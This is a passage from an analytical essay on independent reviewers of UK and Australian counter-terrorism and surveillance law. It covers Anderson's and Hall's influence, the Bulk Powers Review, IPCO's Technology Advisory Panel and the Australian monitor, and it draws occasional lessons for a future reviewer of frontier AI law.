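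The Home Office refused to publish even a redacted version of the September report, so nobody outside government can judge whether the evidence supported Anderson's advice. He regretted the refusal, because a reviewer may need to show that advice was based on evidence and politically neutral. For those six days he was in effect a security-cleared adviser to ministers. Parliament had to take his conclusion on trust, and largely did. Even the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had consistently opposed relocation, reluctantly accepted his judgement.

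### Port powers: thirteen changes out of fourteen

Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 let the police, without needing any suspicion, hold a traveller at a port or airport for up to nine hours to find out whether they were a terrorist. A traveller who refused to answer questions committed a crime.

In 2011 a man who believed the police had treated him unfairly asked the High Court for permission to challenge the power, and Mr Justice Collins refused. He said that the power had existed in some form since 1974, and that its effectiveness and the need for it had been "confirmed by the annual reports of Lord Carlile", who had left the reviewer's post that year. He held that the power was necessary in a democratic society and that the contrary was "not arguable".

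This paragraph of the judgment is an example of the veil effect. Lord Carlile had reported that the power was useful and necessary in general. The judge used that finding to help dispose of one man's complaint before any court had heard it in full, though Lord Carlile had probably never looked at that man's case. The legal argument was also less hopeless than it seemed. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held, in another traveller's case, that the power as it stood in 2011 breached the right to private life. Hall accepts one of that court's points, that it is harder to hold the police to account when they need no suspicion.

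Anderson was less certain about Schedule 7 than his predecessor. In his first two annual reports on the Terrorism Acts, he called for a full public consultation covering 14 elements of the power. The Home Secretary eventually agreed to consult, but only on six proposed changes. The resulting bill cut the maximum detention from nine hours to six but did not address the larger questions. One of these was whether the police could copy the contents of a traveller's phone without suspicion or a warrant, a practice that Anderson's reports had first brought to public attention.

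Then, in August 2013, police at Heathrow used Schedule 7 to detain David Miranda, whom they suspected of carrying secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Anderson explained the power to broadcasters 16 times in one day. Two parliamentary committees examined the power, and MPs and peers tabled new amendments. The High Court ruled that a detained traveller could have a solicitor present during questioning, and the government amended the law to match. By 2016, Anderson reported, 13 of the 14 elements had changed "by a variety of routes".

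That figure may overstate Anderson's influence. He had named 14 things that deserved consultation, so a change to one of them was not necessarily the change he wanted. Some changes came from judges or from the uproar over Miranda. But the government gives him some of the credit. In March 2015, Theresa May wrote to him that Parliament had amended Schedule 7 the year before "in light of your previous recommendations".

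On one question Anderson was more cautious than Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wanted the police to meet a stricter test of suspicion than he did before using their more intrusive powers. He wondered whether his view came from the time he had spent watching officers at work in the ports. Kwak's account of cultural capture predicts this sort of drift in outlook, and Anderson deserves credit for raising the possibility.

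Police carried out 35,004 Schedule 7 examinations at ports in 2014 and only 2,501 in Great Britain in 2024. Hall gives several reasons for the fall, including better targeting and the extra paperwork that followed the 2014 reform, which requires officers to detain a traveller formally after the first hour. He also believes that officers are wary of misusing the power. All the counter-terrorism border officers he spoke to knew of a report in which he had criticised one use of it. Officers may be reluctant to tell their reviewer that they don't know his work, but this is still one of the few signs that a reviewer affects the people who apply the law day to day.

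The examinations that remain have become more intrusive. The police formally detained about 15% of the people they examined in 2018 and about 63% in 2024, largely because copying and searching a modern phone takes so long. Hall argues that this may be turning a power to question travellers into a power to search their data. The police publish how often they take fingerprints and DNA, but not how often they download a phone's data or keep the phone, and Hall has asked for those figures.

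### A Question of Trust

Anderson's largest report came about because Parliament had to replace a law. In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the directive under which phone and internet companies kept records of customers' communications. The police used these records heavily, and the government rushed a substitute through Parliament in a matter of days. To win the support of Labour and the Liberal Democrats, it agreed that the new Act would expire at the end of 2016 and that Anderson would review the whole law on surveillance before then. Snowden's disclosures had already left the privacy and security camps deeply suspicious of each other.

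Home Office officials advised Anderson to keep the task narrow, since Parliament was unlikely to have time for a substantial bill, but he ignored the advice. His report, *A Question of Trust*, ran to 306 pages before annexes, and he delivered it the day before the general election of May 2015 so that nobody could accuse him of tailoring it to the winner. It called the existing law "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates". Its 125 recommendations included an entirely new statute, approval of warrants by judges, and a powerful new oversight body. By Anderson's account, the government put the "overwhelming majority" into the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

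Some of the departures were important. Anderson wanted judges to authorise warrants. The government left that role with ministers but required a judge's approval as well, a "double lock" that a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, had proposed. The Act also let the government require companies to keep records of the internet services their customers connected to. Anderson had found the evidence for this power inadequate, though the government later put a stronger case to parliamentary committees. A tally of the 125 recommendations counts them all equally, whether they concern who authorises surveillance warrants or a point of drafting.

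The report must also have been easier to accept because it did not recommend taking away any capability the intelligence agencies already used. Still, this case is probably the best evidence that a reviewer has altered the course of legislation. A new law was coming anyway, but officials had expected a modest one, and Parliament passed a complete replacement along the lines Anderson had proposed. He attributes the result partly to a friendly press, the support of judges and parliamentarians, the think tank's panel and political calculation.

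He also noticed that reviewers' proposals are more likely to be acted on when ministers choose the topic. Proposals on topics that reviewers choose themselves often go unused until a court, a committee or a newspaper takes them up. The reviewer's influence is greatest where the job is in effect "to arbitrate a difference between powerful people". Two reports that ministers requested from Anderson were exceptions, one on stripping people of citizenship and the other on deporting people to countries that promised not to torture them. Neither had much to influence, because the government had not used the citizenship power in the year he reviewed and the deportations had stopped by the time he finished.

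### State threats: a report that waited for an emergency

Hall's most visible success has a similar history. Terrorism law allows the Home Secretary to proscribe a group, which makes membership or support a crime. This power was poorly suited to arms of a foreign state, such as Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). In February 2024 Hall also became the first reviewer of state threats law, which covers spying, sabotage and other hostile acts by foreign governments. That December the then Home Secretary asked him to identify which terrorism powers "could be emulated" against states, according to the explanatory notes on UK Parliament's website. His May 2025 report recommended a new power similar to proscription. The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 became law on 8 July 2026, and the government used it against the IRGC five days later.

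The Home Office says that Hall's recommendation "led to" the power. But the question he was answering already assumed that some of the terrorism powers were worth copying, and fourteen months passed between his report and the Act. Defence Online (2026) links the Act to a government commitment that followed a wave of antisemitic attacks, and The Jerusalem Post's *Britain proscribes IRGC, HAYI as terror group after attacks on Jewish community* reports that ministers fast-tracked the bill. Most likely, the attacks made the government act urgently, and it took much of the design from a scheme already worked out by Hall, who had a reputation for independence.

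Ministers may have left out some of Hall's cautions. *Silencing the Scribes*, by the Substack writer thomaster, reports that he wanted the Act's "reasonable excuse" defence to cover information as well, and that the government refused. This is thin evidence, but if the report is right, the government followed a familiar pattern of taking the power a reviewer recommends and declining a safeguard. Relocation and the designation of state bodies both gave ministers more power, so a reviewer's main effect may not be to restrain the state. A reviewer of frontier AI law might equally tell a government that its powers were too weak.

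### What an accepted recommendation is worth

The share of recommendations that the government accepts is a rough measure of a reviewer's influence. Hall's report on 2023 contained ten. In December 2025, the Home Secretary's *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025) accepted seven, accepted two in part and rejected one.

| What Hall asked for | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Three senior ministers should meet to discuss terrorism law and humanitarian aid | Accepted |
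| Consult a group of charities, banks and officials on reform | Accepted |
| Consider how port powers should work when phones hold so much data | Accepted |
| Consider a law against computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred | Accepted |
| Consider special case-management forms for terrorism trials in Northern Ireland | Accepted |
| Amend the code of practice to deal with x-rays of freight | Accepted |
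| Resume official statistics on the length of terrorism sentences | Accepted |
| Collect and publish statistics on arrests and searches of released terrorist offenders | Partly: collect them, and publish later if feasible |
| Let judges decide whether certain older offences had a terrorist connection | Partly: judges for police powers, a minister for lie-detector tests |
| Impose no more TPIMs until suspects without money are sure of legal funding to challenge them | Rejected |

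The government accepted seven of the ten recommendations, but five of those committed it only to meet, consult or consider. It flatly refused only the one that would have stopped ministers using a power. Mahmood said that TPIMs must respond to operational needs and cannot wait for decisions on legal aid, which an independent agency makes. She offered an internal review of past funding decisions instead.

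The government can also accept a recommendation while pursuing a policy that goes against it. Hall wanted the government to consider how to keep phone seizures at ports from becoming routine. The Home Secretary agreed that this was an important issue, but by the time of Hall's next report a government bill before Parliament would let the police keep a traveller's phone for 14 days instead of seven. The recommendation on computer programs came from Hall's study of generative AI, which examined whether existing law could deal with seven kinds of terrorist harm. Mahmood promised to include it in work on "wider AI legislative plans". A year later Britain still had no frontier AI statute, although a narrow offence of this kind would not need one.

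The same count can understate a reviewer's influence, because some recommendations take years to succeed. In his report on 2021, Hall suggested a new court order to divert children from terrorism prosecutions. The government included such orders, called "youth diversion orders", in a bill that was before Parliament in 2025. A tally made a year after his report would have missed this. Police can also change their practice without any formal reply. Hall had asked in several reports why police in Northern Ireland nearly always used special terrorism powers of arrest when ordinary ones might do. The police have now shown him draft guidance under which officers should use the least severe power possible.

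A reviewer's influence is not always publicly visible at the time. In 2015 the Home Office showed Anderson a draft Counter-Extremism Bill, which would have created coercive orders against loosely defined "extremist activity". He later called it the document that had alarmed him most in the job. He sent officials a frank private letter and published 15 questions for MPs to ask if the bill appeared, but it never did. Anderson claims no particular credit, since others who saw the draft probably disliked it too. Nobody can say for certain whether he helped to stop the bill, and a table of his recommendations would not show it if he had.

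Refusals are just as hard to interpret. In March 2015 May turned down a narrower definition of terrorism, bail for people arrested under the Terrorism Act, and the statutory right of access to secrets. Anderson had recommended bail "in full expectation of rejection", as he meant some of his recommendations to put a view on record. The refusal to narrow the definition is more serious, because the Supreme Court had said that his concerns about it deserved serious consideration. May replied that change would be premature while related cases were before the courts. These refusals, and the one over TPIM funding, suggest that governments resist most when a recommendation would limit a central power or strengthen the reviewer's own position, but they do not always resist, as the safeguards that Anderson won in 2014 show.

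The number of times people quote a reviewer is no better a measure of influence. In a Commons debate on TPIMs in January 2014, nine speakers, including the Home Secretary and her Labour shadow, cited one of Anderson's reports to support a variety of positions. Anderson observed that in heated debates, politicians tend to quote the reports selectively instead of learning from them.

A fairer test would be to follow each recommendation for perhaps ten years and record who else was asking for the same thing, whether ministers had already decided to do it, and what they left out. That would require better public information about how officials use the powers. In eight of the nine recommendations in his report on 2024, Hall asks public bodies for such figures, analysis or explanations. For example, he asks how often the police stop the same traveller more than once in a year, and how many people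 the Scottish police detain at ports. None of the eight would change a law, but if the authorities publish the figures, outsiders will be able to check some of what they now have to take on the reviewer's word.

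## What cleared access has and has not revealed

In 2012, David Anderson complained publicly that officials' briefings on secret evidence in civil courts were too thin. He had no legal right to see more, and the subject was outside his statutory duties. But ministers were preparing what became the Justice and Security Act 2013, and an unconvinced reviewer could have lost them votes. Officials then let him read seven cases in full.

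Seven files could support Anderson's conclusion that some claims called for the option of a secret hearing, because one genuine example proves that such cases exist, no matter who chose the files. But seven files could not show how common such cases were, and Anderson called the category "small but indeterminate".

Anderson first questioned British officials about the related claim of American worries over shared intelligence. When campaigners and parliamentarians remained sceptical, he went to Washington and asked at the White House, the State and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies. He found "nervousness", and Parliament's human rights committee accepted this finding after questioning him in detail.

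These findings helped the government, but Anderson thought it was asking for too much on other points. He wanted judges, rather than one party, to decide whether a case needed secret evidence, and he thought claimants might sometimes want such a hearing too. Amendments along these lines became law after the government lost some votes and conceded others. During the debates, 14 MPs and 17 peers referred to his evidence 87 times. Only about half of those references concerned his conclusions on classified matters. The rest concerned opinions that a good lawyer could have formed from public sources, and Anderson says that many of his ideas came from practitioners and academics. Politicians may have listened to him on these other questions because he had seen the classified files, even though the files could not settle them.

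### The Bulk Powers Review

A reviewer of frontier AI law would often have to judge a secret technical capability, such as the NSA's classified benchmark. The closest precedent is Anderson's review in the summer of 2016, a year after *A Question of Trust*. The Investigatory Powers Bill would give MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, four "bulk" powers to collect data on large numbers of people, most of whom they did not suspect of anything. The Labour opposition wanted someone independent to check whether the agencies needed these powers, and the government agreed. Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group that had campaigned on the bill, cautiously welcomed the decision.

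Anderson had about three months. The necessary security vetting takes around six, or four if officials hurry, so he could recruit only people who already had it. Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering before 2005. Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, where he regularly used the agencies' reports. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had acted for suspects' interests in secret hearings and was used to challenging intelligence evidence. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, defended choosing Nowill, arguing that the team could not have challenged GCHQ on technical points without his rare knowledge of its systems. That is probably true, but it means the team member best able to challenge GCHQ was one of its former directors.

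The four reviewers questioned about 85 intelligence officials and examined about 60 case studies. They watched analysts at work, read intelligence reports written at the time of the operations, and asked whether other methods would have worked as well. By early July, agency staff had spent more than 2,200 hours on the review.

Anderson put the burden of proof on the agencies, which had to show that a power was both useful and necessary. A power was useful if it had contributed significantly to identifying, understanding or acting on a threat. It did not need to have stopped an attack alone, because intelligence operations nearly always draw on several sources. It was necessary if it had achieved something that less intrusive methods could not. Anderson did not ask whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, such as on more armed police, because he had no evidence on the costs and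 considered how to spend it a political choice.

| Power | What it allows | Some of the evidence | Operational case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Copying communications in transit, mainly overseas ones, and searching them | 13 case studies; a source for just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtaining records of who contacted whom from phone and internet companies | 25 case studies; a source for about 5% of GCHQ's reports | Proven |
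| Bulk personal datasets | Keeping large databases about people, most of them of no interest to the agencies | Case studies from MI5 and MI6; daily use | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hacking devices abroad on a large scale | No use so far; hypothetical cases and examples of narrower hacking | "Distinct (though not yet proven)" |

One interception case in the review shows what access adds. Liberty had read the government's published summary of an operation against a group of extremists and argued that GCHQ could have found them by intercepting known suspects and following their contacts. This argument was reasonable on the published facts. But Anderson knew that the extremists were using several means of communication to hide their activities, which the government had left out of the summary, and that following contacts would not have led to the email address GCHQ found. He agreed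 with Liberty that the published examples were too vague to analyse properly.

Access also revealed facts less convenient for the agencies. MI6 said that without bulk personal datasets it would be slower, take more risks and miss opportunities, but it did not claim that it would be unable to work. GCHQ expected bulk interception to remain as valuable for defence against cyber-attacks but thought it might become less valuable elsewhere. The government was asking Parliament for a power to hack in bulk, although GCHQ had so far managed with operations that a targeted warrant would have covered.

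### Who chose the case studies

The agencies chose the case studies they supplied to the review. Anderson found the government's categories of intelligence work incoherent, so at his request the agencies also wrote the description of that work he used to measure usefulness.

This limits what the case studies can prove. If GCHQ had run 10,000 operations, it could have supplied 13 impressive examples whether bulk interception had been indispensable in 5,000 of them or in only 50. The case studies are strong evidence that the powers sometimes achieve what nothing else could, but weak evidence of how often they do. Anderson's finding that other methods could not have replaced the bulk powers in the "great majority" of case studies applies only to the examples the agencies wanted him to see.

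Anderson called the interception cases a small sample of the agencies' work and wrote that a few success stories, however well documented, could not establish a power's overall value. He therefore asked for figures on how often the agencies used each power, records of failures, and internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that hurt the agencies' case. The request was apparently unprecedented. The agencies quickly handed over many unredacted papers, some of which described shortcomings and lack of success. Anderson took this as a sign that they were being frank.

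These papers are probably better evidence than the case studies, especially the papers that officials wrote to set priorities, with no outsider to persuade. But some of the papers he quotes, MI6's documents on personal datasets, were business proposals that set out the budget the system would need, and officials who want money have a reason to praise what they want to buy. The usage figures also have limits. GCHQ drew on bulk interception for nearly half of its intelligence reports, but this doesn't show how many of those reports it could have written without it.

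The team could not examine every case equally closely. GCHQ supplied four of the 13 interception cases after the main visit, and the team did not question the people involved in those four or see the documents, although Anderson already knew two of the cases from earlier work. William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, had told Parliament that bulk collection overwhelms analysts with data. Anderson rejected this partly because the 55 people he met at GCHQ consistently told him otherwise. They all worked for the same agency, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, but Anderson had also seen how GCHQ filters its data and had read its internal papers.

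A review of this kind can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. Anderson did not accept that the agencies had proved the case for bulk hacking. The US privacy board had found that the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records was of minimal value against terrorism, and Anderson did not dispute this.

Some of the review's weaknesses would be easy to reduce. A reviewer could draw a random sample from the full list of operations, or choose a few weeks and ask to see everything the agency did with the power in that time. Three months might have been too short for this in 2016, but a standing office could do it every year. An AI reviewer could similarly draw a random sample of the models that officials had tested, including those they had passed without concern.

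### Why Anderson left proportionality to Parliament

A power can be useful and necessary and still be wrong because it intrudes too far into the lives of innocent people. Lawyers call such a power disproportionate. The Home Secretary set the review's terms of reference after consulting the opposition, and they excluded both proportionality and the question of what safeguards the powers should have.

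Anderson agreed with this limit. He later wrote that he would have resisted any request to rule on proportionality. He thought that in such a contested field the office would best protect its reputation by keeping to conclusions that demonstrably followed from the evidence, and that broader value judgements belonged to Parliament. He avoided calling the powers "necessary" in his conclusions, in case readers took the word as overall approval. He wrote that it would be dangerous to enact every intrusive power that worked: "that way lies a police state".

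There is a good argument for this division of labour. Access to secrets gives a reviewer better facts than other people have but not better values, and voters cannot remove a reviewer whose values they dislike. But proportionality also depends on facts, such as how many people's data an agency collects and how often an analyst looks at it, and many of these are secret too. A reviewer can report such facts without deciding whether the benefits justify the intrusion. Anderson's report included some, such as the number of known breaches of the rules on personal datasets, but he concentrated on the benefits because the government and opposition had asked him to examine those.

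Readers did not always notice the limit. In *UK terror-law watchdog has given a green light to powers*, Watts (2016) told readers of The Independent that the watchdog had given the powers "the go-ahead", although Anderson had said nothing about whether Parliament should grant them. This is a mild form of the veil effect. By Anderson's account, nobody in Parliament challenged his conclusions, and the bill went ahead.

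### The Technology Advisory Panel

Anderson expected his findings to become outdated quickly. Wider use of encryption might make interception less useful, and new hacking methods might damage the devices they were used on, so his only recommendation was a permanent panel of security-cleared academics and industry experts to advise on changing technology and ways to reduce intrusion. Parliament added this Technology Advisory Panel to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies, and the judicial commissioners who approve warrants. The commissioners don't have to follow its advice, according to *Technology Advisory Panel*, a page on the website of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

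The panel first met formally in December 2018. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reported that by 2025 it had six members, each contracted for 20 days a year. Their contracted days add up to about half of one full-time job, although the chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says she works more than hers. The agencies they help to oversee had a combined budget of £4.5 billion. Three members were academics and three had backgrounds in defence or intelligence, including at least two with careers at GCHQ. IPCO invites candidates and does not advertise the posts.

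Anderson had wanted to exclude the agencies' current staff and contractors, but not former ones, so this mix is roughly what he proposed. It also reflects how few suitable people hold the clearance. When he reviewed the Act again in 2023, his team consisted of a barrister and a technical consultant who was a member of the panel, according to the UK government's published version of his report.

Much of the panel's work is teaching. Its members have written short guides to encryption and cloud computing, trained judges and IPCO staff in AI, and accompanied inspectors on visits to the agencies. Calder explained that an inspector may know what to find out but not how to ask, or may not understand the answer. In 2019 a panel member advised the judicial commissioner who then approved the first trial of internet connection records, which show what online services a person has used. In 2025 the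 panel published a framework for judging whether the use of an AI model in an investigation is proportionate. IPCO (2025) describes it as an aid to decision-makers that does not replace the legal test.

The panel also tried to develop a scientific, numerical measure of intrusion. Calder had hoped, for instance, to compare data on a few people over longer and shorter periods. She found that too much depended on context and now doubts there will ever be such a measure. Her experience supports Anderson's view that experts cannot settle proportionality on Parliament's behalf.

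The panel's influence on important decisions is harder to establish. Calder told Computer Weekly that nobody had ignored its advice during her time there. But the magazine understood that the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, had not consulted the panel before approving a secret order against Apple in January 2025. In response to the order, Apple stopped offering British customers its strongest encryption for stored data. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that the order existed, and Calder could not discuss it.

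### When the people under review have something to hide

The panel's most important known contribution was helping to investigate a serious compliance failure at MI5, which had been mishandling data obtained under warrants. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* credits the panel with "crucial support" during the investigation. MI5 staff had known of problems in 2015 and 2016, and internal documents compared parts of the system to the "Wild West", but MI5 told neither the Home Secretary nor its overseers. According to Computer Weekly, IPCO identified serious deficiencies in November 2018 with the panel's help, and its inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 the following year. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully.

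MI5 was thus keeping quiet about these problems around the time it opened its papers to Anderson's team. Nothing suggests it misled him about usefulness, the subject of his review. But he had treated the agencies' willingness to hand over unflattering papers as a sign of frankness, and that willingness did not show that they were being frank about other subjects.

A more recent case reflects worse on the overseers. MI5 gave IPCO false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent, and IPCO rewrote a critical draft report in MI5's favour. IPCO later said MI5 had "misled" it. A BBC journalist with no right of access exposed the false statements in 2025.

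Legal powers did not prevent either failure. The panel has a statutory power to demand documents and has never used it. Calder prefers to rely on trust and thinks a more formal system would be bureaucratic. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International, one of the groups that brought the tribunal case, answers that overseers must verify what the agencies tell them. The power does not help much when nobody outside the agencies knows which document to demand, but an overseer who never uses it may make concealment less risky.

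The incentives in these cases were different from those in Anderson's two reviews. In 2012 and 2016 the government wanted something from Parliament, and a reviewer who had not seen enough could withhold his support. In 2016 Anderson reminded the heads of the three agencies that they needed to disclose as much as possible to persuade him. When MI5 had made mistakes, disclosing them could only hurt it. Four cases are few, and nobody can count the failures that overseers never discovered, but these cases suggest that officials and developers would be more open with an AI reviewer when they wanted approval for a new power or model than when something had gone wrong.

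Vetting also gives the people under review influence over who reviews them. IPCO tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations. Former police and intelligence officers supported the appointment, but MI5 objected that his work with privacy groups raised doubts about whether he could be trusted with secrets. The Home Office refused him clearance, and IPCO gave up. A court later found the refusal unfair.

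Overseers also need enough people and independence to use their access. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 increased its powers and resources. But in December 2025 the committee was still complaining of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resourcing and remit, although it welcomed the first signs of action (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).

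### What reaches the public

Anderson's report on the bulk powers had no redactions and no secret annex. He considered an annex but decided against it because the people he was trying to inform could not have read it. In *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the report the most detailed examination of the powers. Anderson also persuaded the agencies to let him reveal that they had outside scientific advisers, whose existence had been secret.

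A report without redactions can still leave out much, because its author knows what the censor would remove. Anderson wrote that he could give "only a flavour" of the classified material, and that the summaries did not reflect how much work his team had put into the case studies. The law prohibited him from disclosing many details about interception warrants, and officials would not let him break down the figures on GCHQ's use of bulk interception any further. Officials also checked the text for errors and security risks and asked for fairly minor changes, though he says nobody pressed him to alter his views.

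The effect is strongest for the most important evidence. In one case, analysts had identified members of an extremist cell from patterns in their behaviour, and Anderson believed that nobody would have discovered them otherwise. He wrote that he knew of a "very real threat" of a mass-casualty attack that had been averted, but that he could not publish further details. This may be the report's best argument for bulk interception, and readers have to take it on trust. They know even less about his report on relocating terrorism suspects, which the Home Office never published.

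Secrecy can also hide the existence of the thing under review. While writing *A Question of Trust*, Anderson received a full briefing on the bulk acquisition of phone records by MI5 and GCHQ. The government had not yet admitted this, so he did not mention it in the report, which came out in June 2015. Ministers chose to make it public that November.

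## Australia's monitor: stronger powers and a weaker office

The Australian monitor does much the same job as the UK terrorism reviewer, but with the statutory powers that Anderson wanted and Theresa May refused him. Despite these powers, it was the weaker office between 2014 and 2017, because governments left the post empty for long periods and its holder had too few staff.

### What the law provides

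Australia passed its first counter-terrorism laws in 2002, and for the rest of the decade governments appointed reviewers only occasionally. Parliament created a permanent post in April 2010. Under the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010*, the monitor examines how counter-terrorism and national security laws operate, and whether they are effective, still necessary, proportionate to the threat and safe for individual rights. The monitor also checks whether officials are using the laws for unrelated purposes. The job includes judging proportionality, which Anderson was glad to leave to Parliament when he reviewed the bulk powers.

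The Act bars the monitor from considering individual complaints and from reviewing agencies' priorities or use of resources. A ban on examining resources would hamper a reviewer of frontier AI law, since a testing scheme might fail because the testers had too few engineers.

The monitor can hold hearings, summon witnesses, put them under oath and demand documents. According to *The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism*, by the legal scholar Jessie Blackbourn (2017), anyone who fails to hand over what the monitor demands risks up to six months in prison, and Britain has nothing comparable. These powers seem to cover any person, not only officials, so a similar clause might let an AI reviewer question a developer's staff. The Act also protects people who hand over material from liability under secrecy provisions, but only if those provisions are made by or under legislation. An engineer at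 an AI company would more often be bound by a confidentiality agreement, so an AI reviewer's statute would need a wider protection.

On paper, the Australian office has the advantage in almost every respect.

| | UK terrorism reviewer | Australian monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Sections scattered across several Acts | One Act devoted to the office |
| Remit | Only the laws that Parliament has named | A list of security laws, plus any other federal law so far as it relates to them |
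| Access to secrets | Custom | Summonses, oaths and demands for documents, with criminal penalties |
| Time limit for publishing reports | None | 30 days |
| Who chooses the office-holder | Ministers, after a panel assesses candidates | The Governor-General, after the Prime Minister consults the Leader of the Opposition |
| Working pattern | About three days a week | Part-time until 2023, then full-time |

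The Australian government must publish the monitor's reports within 30 days of delivery, according to the monitor's office, known as INSLM from the initials of the post. INSLM's *Defining terrorism* says that the monitor delivered a report on the legal definition of terrorism on 20 October 2026, and that the Attorney-General had until 20 November to present it to Parliament. The office adds that governments generally use most of the time they have. In Counsel, Hall gave the limit as 14 days, a figure he had from James Renwick, a former monitor. Parliament has rewritten the reporting rules since 2021, so a different limit may have applied when Renwick was speaking in 2022.

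### An empty office

Before the 2010 Act, an Australian Senate committee examined an earlier bill for a similar reviewer. It supported the bill in principle but wanted a three-person panel with staggered terms, according to its recommendations on the Parliament of Australia website. The Act met several of the committee's other requests, including a defined remit and an annual report, but it created a single part-time monitor, so the office could stop working whenever that person left.

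The first monitor, the barrister Bret Walker, took up the post in April 2011, a year after the Act. iTnews' *Govt names new national security law watchdog* reports that in March 2014, shortly before his term ended, the government announced that it would abolish the office as part of a campaign against red tape. It reversed the decision in July, after introducing several major national security laws, presumably because it was hard to justify abolishing the reviewer while asking for new powers.

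The post still stood empty until about the end of 2014, when Roger Gyles, a former judge, became acting monitor while he waited for his security vetting. He was formally appointed in August 2015 and resigned for personal reasons at the end of October 2016. *Silk picked to monitor national security laws* (Coade, 2017) reports that Renwick began as acting monitor the following February. In all, nobody held the post for nearly two of the first seven years after Parliament created it. Britain also had a long gap before Hall's appointment.

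The monitor's workload grew while the office was vacant. The monitor had until September 2017 to review control orders, preventative detention, the domestic intelligence agency's powers to question and detain people, a ban on travel to certain areas, and police powers to stop and search. In February of that year, Blackbourn pointed out that nobody was in post to start these reviews. During the vacancy, Parliament had also passed a law requiring the monitor to carry out a further review later.

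Gyles had also struggled with staffing. His only adviser left partway through his first inquiry, which delayed the report for months. By February 2016 the office had the equivalent of four full-time staff. His two annual reports ran to 11 and 24 pages including appendices, whereas Walker had produced four detailed annual reports under the same Act. Blackbourn complained that Gyles's reports described the terrorist threat, changes in the law and the monitor's own activities, but did not evaluate how the laws were working, which was the main purpose of the office.

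The page counts make Gyles's tenure look worse than it was, because he put most of his effort into separate reports requested by the government, some of which Blackbourn thought detailed. But those requests show how ministers can direct a reviewer's attention without interfering in any conclusion. The Act lets the Prime Minister refer subjects to the monitor, change the terms of a reference and decide which references the monitor handles first. If the monitor has few staff, frequent requests may leave no time for the laws that ministers would prefer nobody to examine. Anderson's commissioned reports had much the same effect.

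Acting appointments have shortened some of the gaps. After Renwick left in 2020, Grant Donaldson became acting monitor in July (Zhang 2020, *New Independent National Security Legislation Monitor appointed*) and was later appointed permanently (The Canberra Times, *National security law watchdog appointed after four months*). An acting monitor is better than an empty post, but Gyles and Renwick each spent more than half a year in the acting role, while ministers could still decide not to appoint them permanently. An acting monitor who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending those ministers. Nothing suggests that any of the three softened a report, but it would be hard to tell if one had.

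The office has since become stronger. Jake Blight, the fifth monitor, took up the post in November 2023 and was the first to work full-time. The government provided A$8.8 million over four years, as Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, announced in *Appointment of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor*. The contents of the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) show that by December 2025 Parliament had added sections on the monitor's independence and staff, and a duty to fill any vacancy "as soon as practicable".

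That duty is already being tested, because the government does not appear to have named a successor to Blight by early December. His term ended on 25 November 2026, according to the Australian government directory's entry for the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor*. A two-week gap would do little harm, but the government had known for three years when Blight would leave. The British government, which has no such detailed statute, announced Rupert Jones's appointment a week before he took over from Hall.

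### Blight's reviews and the government's replies

Hall thought that continuing to practise as barristers helped keep the reviewers independent. Blight, by contrast, had worked in national security law for almost 25 years, including as a legal adviser to the government and as deputy head of the watchdog that inspects the intelligence agencies, according to INSLM's *The Current Monitor*. His reports show little sign that he shared the agencies' outlook, although Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict that someone with his career would.

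In July 2025 he reported to the government on three powers that let the federal police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission secretly disrupt data, take over online accounts and gain access to networks. He called the system for issuing the warrants "not fit for purpose". Tribunal members had issued every warrant he examined, using a process that dated from a time when searches were physical. He recommended that retired judges issue the warrants, with independent technical advice and with public interest monitors taking part. He said the police should keep all three powers and the Commission two, but only if the government introduced this system.

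The government replied in February 2026. According to INSLM's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose*, it agreed that the Commission should lose the power to disrupt data. It also said it would extend the powers, which were due to expire in September, while it considered Blight's other recommendations. It only "noted" the proposed warrant system and left it to a wider reform of surveillance law, which began in 2020 and was supposed to take two years. The agencies therefore kept most of their powers without the safeguard that Blight had made a condition of his support, as has happened in Britain. A reviewer of AI law who thinks a power is acceptable only with a safeguard should perhaps recommend that the power expire on a fixed date unless the safeguard is in place.

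Blight's next major report, on sabotage, espionage and foreign interference, reached Parliament in July 2026. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (2021) had required a monitor to begin reviewing most of these offences as soon as practicable after the third anniversary of the 2018 law that created them. Parliament received the results about five years after that anniversary. A legal duty to review a law means somebody must eventually do it, but after a similar delay, a report on frontier AI law might describe a technology nobody uses any more.

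The report shows what a reviewer can learn by questioning officials. Blight said in LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press* that, after months of consultation, no agency could give an example of conduct that one of the offences covered and the others didn't. The agencies had good reason to produce an example, so their failure to do so is fairly strong evidence that the offence was unnecessary.

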